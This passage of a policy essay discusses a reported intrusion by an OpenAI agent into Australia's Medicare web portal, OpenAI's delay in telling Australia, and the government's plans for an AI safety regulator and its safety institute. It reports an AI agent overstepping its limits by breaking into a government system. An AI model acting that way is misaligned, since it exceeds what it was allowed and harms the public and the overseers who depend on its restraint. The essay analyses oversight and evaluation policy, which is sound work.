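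OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that ministers called the impact relatively minor. But the case shows that a country can be harmed by an AI system that it didn't build, buy or ask for. In October Narayan, the British AI minister, called a similar breach in Britain likely, "if not inevitable", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Says an OpenAI Medicare-Style Breach Is Likely* (2026).

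OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. Staff read the email the next day and took the portal offline on 15 September. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also asks why the government's own systems had not noticed the intrusion.

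Australia's policy had begun to change before the government knew any of this. In December 2025 it dropped plans for mandatory rules on high-risk AI (IDM, *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*). In July 2026 it reversed course and promised to legislate national AI standards. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, mostly discusses the electricity and water that data centres use and the rights of artists whose work trains AI, and leaves consumer safety for a later statement.

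The breach seems to have made frontier AI central to that plan. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach and announced a new AI safety regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) presents the regulator as a response to the breach. Companies would have to manage serious risks, report incidents quickly and allow independent assessment of their models, or face fines. However, Charlton said the breach had confirmed the government's existing priorities, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

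These are still plans. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* reports that the review asked the government to consider several of the duties, and the legislation will not reach parliament until 2027. Police have not opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the new rules would give the AI Safety Institute the job of assessing models. This is the strongest evidence that states are buying expertise. In November 2025, Australia planned to have its own testing capability by the end of April 2026. A government that waited for an accident before hiring anyone would lose at least those five months. The article also reports that Australia wants companies to train models in the country, partly because it expects this to bring "access and influence". In July, Prime Minister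 Anthony Albanese had argued in *AI in Australia's interests* that the industry's need for land and energy lets Australia set its terms.

### Cheap signals or useful capacity

A sceptic can accept all these motives and still doubt that the institutes make anyone safer. Australia's institute costs so little per resident that a government with no real concern about AI might fund it for good publicity. The Medicare breach also suggests that officials didn't rely on the institute. They told it about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email, and only after a minister's office had asked whether the institute was involved. The office wanted the institute briefed soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

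The tests may reveal little. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, says in WUSF's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results are hard to apply outside the settings where researchers got them. Anka Reuel of Stanford University adds that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. An institute could therefore approve a dangerous model and leave people less cautious than if it had never been tested.

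The low cost is also an argument for the institutes, because they don't have to achieve much to justify it. Britain's institute has found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that the companies list in their own documentation. Poor evaluation methods are also a reason to pay for better ones, which is what the network mostly does. And if the Medicare incident shows that Australian officials ignored their institute, it also shows that an AI company could wait four weeks to report a break-in without breaking any clear rule, a problem that a law could fix but more testers would not have.

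This reply is convincing for everyday harms and for preparing to regulate, but less so for catastrophe. A small state's institute lowers the risk of catastrophe only if a foreign developer acts on its findings. Australia's planned regulator could make this more likely by fining companies that refuse an independent assessment. The regulator would have much less effect if companies could still release a model after a bad assessment.
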